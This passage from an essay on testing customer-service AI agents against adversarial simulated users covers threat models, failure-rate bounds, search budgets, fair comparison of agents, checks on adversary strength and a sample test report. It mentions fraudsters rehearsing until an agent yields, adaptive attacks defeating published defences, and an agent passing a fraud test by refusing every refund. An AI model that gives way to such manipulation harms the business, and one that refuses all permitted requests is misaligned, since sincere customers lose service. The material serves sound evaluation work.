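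Fraudsters rehearse, so a failure rate that would be excellent with ordinary customers can be unacceptable here. If the agent gives way in 1% of conversations, someone who tries 100 independent times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The fraud test also needs sincere customers, as in TACT-Bench's matched pairs, because otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every refund.

The adversary's access to the target model also matters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversaries who have the model's weights, those who see the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and those who see only the finished text. The shop's customers see only the text. EMBER's reward for near misses in the backing-down test uses the target's word probabilities, so an adversary trained that way has had more help than a fraudster on the shop's website would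 get. A tester who wants a cautious result may accept this, but should report it.

An evaluation should set its turn limit by how long conversations run in the service, rather than by how many turns the adversary can manage. Huang and colleagues mostly stopped at two new turns because of a weakness in their adversary, but a shop whose chats run to 20 turns needs a longer test.

### Where the practice comes from

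Researchers worked out much of this for image classifiers, which small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool. Many defences against such changes failed soon after publication, often because researchers had tested them against weak attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked researchers to begin with a threat model, a statement of the opponent's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they said, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also argued that the reason for a test determines its method. A spam filter whose opponents can't see the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, where the concern is the worst case.

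Two of their rules apply to the shop. One is that the tester should assume the opponent knows how the system works, except for secrets that are easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. The written returns policy is not such a secret, so a fraud test should assume that the fraudster has read it. A one-time login code would qualify, but Mei's zip code doesn't because she can't change it after a leak. Tests of an agent that verifies customers by name and zip code should therefore include some fraudsters who know both.

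The other rule is that an attack counts against the defence only if it stays within the stated threat model. If the shop claims only that its agent serves sincere customers, a customer who lies about what was in the parcel does not refute the claim, though the agent's failure may still be well worth fixing.

The limits on behaviour are harder to carry over. For images, researchers usually allow any change smaller than a chosen distance $\epsilon$, which a program can measure. Conversations have no accepted equivalent. A closer parallel is malicious software rewritten to evade detection, which Carlini and colleagues also mention. The rewritten program can look completely different, but it must still do its harm. Similarly, Mei can say almost anything as long as her goal and facts stay the same, and someone has to judge whether they did.

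### What a failure proves

If the agent fails in a valid conversation, it can fail with a user of that class, even if it succeeds in every later conversation. But one failure gives little information about how often the agent fails. To estimate that, the tester has to keep the adversary unchanged and run it in new conversations.

Even then, the user found by a search gives only a lower bound on the worst failure rate in the class. GPT-5.4 failed 43.8% of telecom conversations with the persona that Xie and colleagues found. That rate is also uncertain, because the test had only 54 tasks. If we cautiously count the three conversations on each task as one, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 33%. The result therefore supports the claim that some persona makes GPT-5.4 fail about a third or more of telecom conversations like these. It doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate with the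 worst persona, which could be 45% or 95%.

### What an absence of failures proves

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen about 4.9% of the time. More generally, with $n$ conversations and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

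For $n = 300$, the limit is 0.99%.

This calculation is easy to misuse. If the 300 conversations consist of 100 tasks run three times each, and each task always turns out the same way, the tester has only 100 independent observations and the limit is 3.0%. If the judge misses one failure in five, a 1% limit on the recorded failure rate corresponds to a limit of about 1.2% on the actual failure rate.

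The limit also applies only to the mix of users in the test. Suppose one simulated customer in 200 mentions a new address late, and the agent always fails with those customers and only those customers. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a test of 300 conversations has a 22% chance of including none of them. A tester who wrote a persona that mentions a new address late would see the agent fail every time.

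The limit also does not apply to each persona separately. If a tester writes 300 personas and tries each once, a persona with a 50% failure rate has a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

Random testing is especially poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. They argue that if a powerful opponent tries to cause a failure and can't, this is strong evidence that chance won't cause one either. But no comparable calculation measures how powerful the opponent was, so the tester needs separate evidence of its strength.

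### Keeping known personas as a floor

Widening the class of allowed users can't make its worst user less damaging. If the shop allows terse customers and then adds annoyed ones, the worst terse customer is still in the class. However, a search of the larger class may return a less damaging customer than a search of the smaller one, because it tries only a few of the possibilities.

This happened to StressSim on airline tasks with gpt-5.4-nano as the agent. The hand-written impatient customer lowered the average success rate from 9.6% to 2.4%, while the instructions StressSim found by search didn't lower it at all. On MultiWOZ, the rules probably excluded the most damaging customer. On the airline tasks they allowed an impatient one, because Sharma and colleagues told their validity judge that a frustrated customer is acceptable, but the search didn't find any customer as damaging.

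A tester should therefore run known personas that fit the class as well as the one found by search, and the reported failure rate should be no lower than the highest rate among the known personas. If a known persona causes failures in 40% of conversations and the search finds one that causes failures in 30%, the worst rate in the class is at least about 40%. The search can also start from the known personas.

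Reporting the highest of several measured rates exaggerates the result, because chance probably raised that rate a little. An evaluation can avoid this by choosing the persona on one set of conversations and reporting its rate on another.

The same problem is more severe when the tester chooses a persona for each task. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers, recommends running many attacks and reporting the best one for each image, and Carlini and colleagues give the same advice. This works for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, because an attack that succeeds once will succeed again. A conversation, however, can fail by chance. Suppose an agent fails 20% of conversations on every task, and the tester tries five personas that make no difference. The agent will fail at least once on 67% of the tasks, which looks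 like a serious weakness but only results from trying five times. If the tester ran new conversations with the persona chosen for each task, the failure rate would return to 20%.

### Whether two agents' scores are comparable

Suppose two suppliers each offer the shop an agent. If both agents are tested with the same fixed personas, their customers follow the same instructions, so it seems reasonable to attribute any difference in scores to the agents. A fitted adversary gives each agent its own customers, so the agent that appears less reliable may have had harder ones.

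Evidence for this worry comes from an older kind of test. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered easy questions out of test sets, using each of 18 models in turn to decide which questions were easy. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models under test could change a lot with the choice of filtering model. The filter also selected too many questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on disputed answers. In smaller experiments, questions written to fool a particular model lowered that model's performance most. These were fixed test sets, not conversations, but a search for adversarial users could plausibly have the same faults.

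Sharma and colleagues, however, object to fixed behaviours on the grounds that an agent could look reliable only because nobody had written the customer it would handle worst. Fixed personas may not be neutral either, because an author who revised a persona while watching one supplier's agent has already fitted it to that agent by hand.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, approach the dispute by asking what each score estimates. Comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would be unfair however many patients were studied. Similarly, a direct attack, which is built on the system under test, and a transfer attack, which is built on a different system, are different conditions, so their success rates measure different things.

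Evaluations can also count failures differently. If one agent always fails on 20% of tasks and never on the rest, while another fails 20% of the time on every task, both fail one conversation in five. But if a tester runs each task five times and counts it as failed when any run fails, the first agent fails 20% of tasks and the second about 67%.

Even when the scores estimate the same thing, each must be accurate. If the judge overlooks one agent's typical mistakes, the comparison is invalid.

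Sharma and colleagues' transfer experiment on retail tasks shows how much the choice of adversary can matter. The table gives average success rates.

| Customer's instructions | gemini-3.8-flash | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Standard user | 0.588 | 0.480 |
| Found for gpt-5.4-nano | 0.456 | 0.488 |
| Found for gemini-3.8-flash | 0.384 | 0.524 |
| Found for gpt-5.6-sol | Not tested | 0.332 |

With the standard user, gemini-3.8-flash leads gpt-5.6-sol by 10.8 points. With the instructions found for gemini-3.8-flash, it trails by 14.0. Although both agents met customers with identical instructions, this second comparison is a poor basis for choosing between them because it is a direct attack on gemini-3.8-flash and a transfer attack on gpt-5.6-sol. The instructions found for gpt-5.4-nano are fairer, since neither agent took part in the search, and with them gpt-5.6-sol leads by only 3.2 points.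 When each agent faces the instructions found for it, gemini-3.8-flash leads by 5.2 points. Each figure is based on 250 conversations, so chance could explain either the 3.2-point or the 5.2-point gap.

### Testing the case for equal budgets

Supporters of fitted adversaries can reply that agents can face different customers as long as the search for those customers uses the same rules, models and number of conversations for each agent. Xie and colleagues ran such a search for seven agents, and the ranking changed. On telecom tasks with the default user, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 94.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 90.7%. With the personas the search found for each agent, Qwen3.7-Plus fell to 54.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash only to 77.7%. The 95% intervals for the two falls, 27.8 to 51.9 points and 3.7 to 22.8 points, don't overlap.

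Those intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for luck in the search. A second search against DeepSeek V4 Flash might have found a much more damaging persona. The search can matter a great deal. In one case, changing the model that rewrites the personas removed most of GPT-5.4's drop on delivery tasks. In the seven-agent comparison, GPT-5.5 wrote the personas for every agent. If it was better at guessing some agents' weaknesses than others', those agents faced more pressure even though the procedure was the same.

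The maths results have the same ambiguity. GLM-5.2 lost almost nothing and GPT-5.4 lost the most, but the scores alone don't show whether GLM-5.2 copes much better with difficult users or the search failed to find its weak point.

Research on image classifiers also suggests that one procedure will not suit every target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences whose developers had already tried attacks adapted to them. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that such attacks need careful tuning to each defence and can't be automated. The conclusion about automation may be too strong now that language models can read a failed conversation and suggest what to try next. But a search that uses the same settings for every agent still omits the tuning they found necessary.

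An evaluation with equal budgets therefore measures only how much damage one particular search can do to each agent in a given number of conversations. A shop might reasonably use the result to choose a supplier, but it doesn't establish which agent has the higher worst-case failure rate. If the search finds a failure rate of 40% for one agent and 30% for the other, both figures are lower bounds on the worst case, and the second agent's true worst rate could be 80%. Nasr and colleagues, who followed each defence's own evaluation set-up, likewise warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

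A better comparison would pool the personas. The tester searches for personas that each agent handles badly, then runs every persona on every agent. The tester uses one batch of conversations to identify each agent's worst persona and another to score the agent on it. All the agents then face the same set of customers, including some fitted to each. This takes many more conversations. For seven agents with one persona each, 54 tasks and three conversations per task, testing every combination takes 7,938 conversations, compared with 1,134 for testing each agent only on its own persona. An agent that joins later needs its own search, or it will have an advantage over the agents whose weaknesses shaped the pool.

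If the ranking is the same with the fixed personas, the pooled personas and each agent's own worst persona, the shop can be fairly confident in it. If the rankings differ, the tester should publish all of them and not name an overall winner.

### Checking that the adversary is strong enough

When a search finds few failures, the agent may be reliable or the search may be weak. Carlini and colleagues list many checks that help tell these two cases apart for image classifiers, and several have close equivalents for conversations. They warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every check.

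The tester can try the search on a deliberately weakened target, a copy of the agent with a planted fault, and check whether the search finds the fault. For the shop, the copy might drop any request that a customer makes after the first tool call. If the search misses this fault, its failure to find anything in the real agent means little. The tester can then make the fault subtler, for example by having the copy drop only one late request in five, to learn how small a weakness the search can detect. Several unrelated faults are better than one, because a search that detects dropped requests may still miss other kinds of fault.

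An evaluation can help justify its adversary by reporting how the failure rate changes with the search budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the length of an attack and checking that its success rate no longer rises. By this test, StressSim's 20 search conversations per task were too few, since doubling them still lowered the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The attack's success rate can also stop rising because the search is stuck. Xie and colleagues note that TIPER's requirement that each change strictly lower the score can block further changes once the score reaches its minimum. Running the search several times from different starting personas would help show whether there are more failures to find.

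Another check is to relax the limits on the simulated user's behaviour until the agent has to fail. A customer who may contradict her own goal in every message should bring the agent's success rate close to zero. If she doesn't, the scoring program or the simulator is probably broken.

Any method that tries hundreds of users will find some failures, so the search has to beat a simpler method given the same number of conversations. In Xie and colleagues' equal-budget comparison on delivery tasks, PPol lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash by 10.0 and 13.3 points, about half as much as TIPER did. But PPol writes a new persona for every task and TIPER uses one throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each method searches. A simpler baseline would be to have the same language model write personas without seeing any failures, test them all, and keep the one that lowers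 the agent's score most. If the search can't beat this baseline, the feedback from the agent isn't helping.

The budget also needs a unit. Huang and colleagues count distinct queries to the target, while StressSim and TIPER count whole conversations. Xie and colleagues logged test conversations in which the agent model ran more than five times on average, so 600 such conversations would require more than 3,000 calls.

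*Held-out tasks.* A claim about the agent in general needs tasks that played no part in building the adversary. TIPER's airline experiment goes further and takes its search, ranking and test tasks from three different releases of the benchmark. This is a harder test of whether the persona works on new tasks, although the interval for the result includes zero. A narrower claim, that some customer makes the agent fail on one particular return task, needs only new conversations on that task.

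The adversary should also be new to the developer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likens a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If the developer repairs the agent after seeing that attack, the next evaluation needs an attack adapted to the repaired version.

*Transfer between targets.* An adversary fitted to an agent should normally reduce that agent's success more than one fitted to another model. If it doesn't, the search against that agent was probably weak. StressSim passes this check on average success for both agents in the table above. But on the chance of at least one success in four attempts, gemini-3.8-flash scored 0.668 both with the adversary instructions found for it and with those found for gpt-5.4-nano. This is consistent with the budget test, where a longer search lowered the same figure.

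TIPER's telecom persona lost most of its effect when another model played the user. A tester should therefore run the final persona with at least two models playing the user and report the results for each. If the results differ greatly, the evaluation's claim should name the model that played the user as well as the persona.

Human testers may try things that no language model suggests. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that tests with fixed attacks had overstated the strength of 12 published defences, which adaptive attacks and human testers then defeated. For the shop, a few experienced members of the returns staff could play difficult customers under the same rules as the simulator. If they quickly find a kind of failure that the search missed, the search was too weak. They don't need to hold as many conversations as the search did, because even one new kind of failure is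 informative. But human testers are expensive and vary in skill, so it is weaker evidence if they find nothing. The human audits of StressSim and TIPER served a different purpose, checking whether the conversations were valid.

### A justification for the shop's agent

A test report can state all this in about a page. In the following example, the shop wants to know whether its agent is reliable with customers who are difficult but sincere. The results are invented.

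> The test covers customers who want a return or exchange that the shop's policy allows, but who are hard to serve. They know only their own orders, what the website tells them and what the agent writes, and they can send up to 20 messages. They may be terse, annoyed, distracted or late with details, and they may leave the agent's wrong guesses uncorrected. They may not invent facts, abandon the goal in their task, or withhold a detail that the agent has asked for twice. The testers searched for a single persona that would cause failures across many orders, because the shop wants to find general weaknesses that it can fix. The search used 600 conversations on 60 tasks. The testers also tried the shop's five existing personas, and spent another 600 conversations on personas that the same language model wrote without seeing any failures. The searched persona caused the most failures on the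 tasks reserved for choosing between them, so the testers fixed its text and ran it three times on each of 100 new tasks. The agent failed 31% of these conversations, compared with 12% for the default customer and 24% for the strongest existing persona. When a different language model played the searched persona, the agent failed 22%. Two judges read every conversation, and the testers excluded the 4% in which the customer broke the rules. The testers also planted five faults in copies of the agent, and the search found four. It missed a fault that occurs only when a customer has paid with two gift cards. Doubling the number of search conversations raised the failure rate by 2 points. Three members of the returns staff held 40 conversations each and found one new kind of failure, in which the agent refunds the wrong one of two identical items. The shop has added a persona for it. On tasks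 like these, at least one kind of difficult sincere customer, played by the language model used in the search, makes the agent fail 23% or more of the time, with 95% confidence. Other customers within the rules may be worse, especially those who pay with several gift cards. The 31% does not predict how often the agent will fail with real customers, because nobody has counted how many of them behave like the persona. It also can't be compared with another agent's score against a different persona. The test did not cover customers who are trying to cheat the shop. The results apply only to the version of the agent that the shop tested, and a change to its model, instructions or tools would require a new search.
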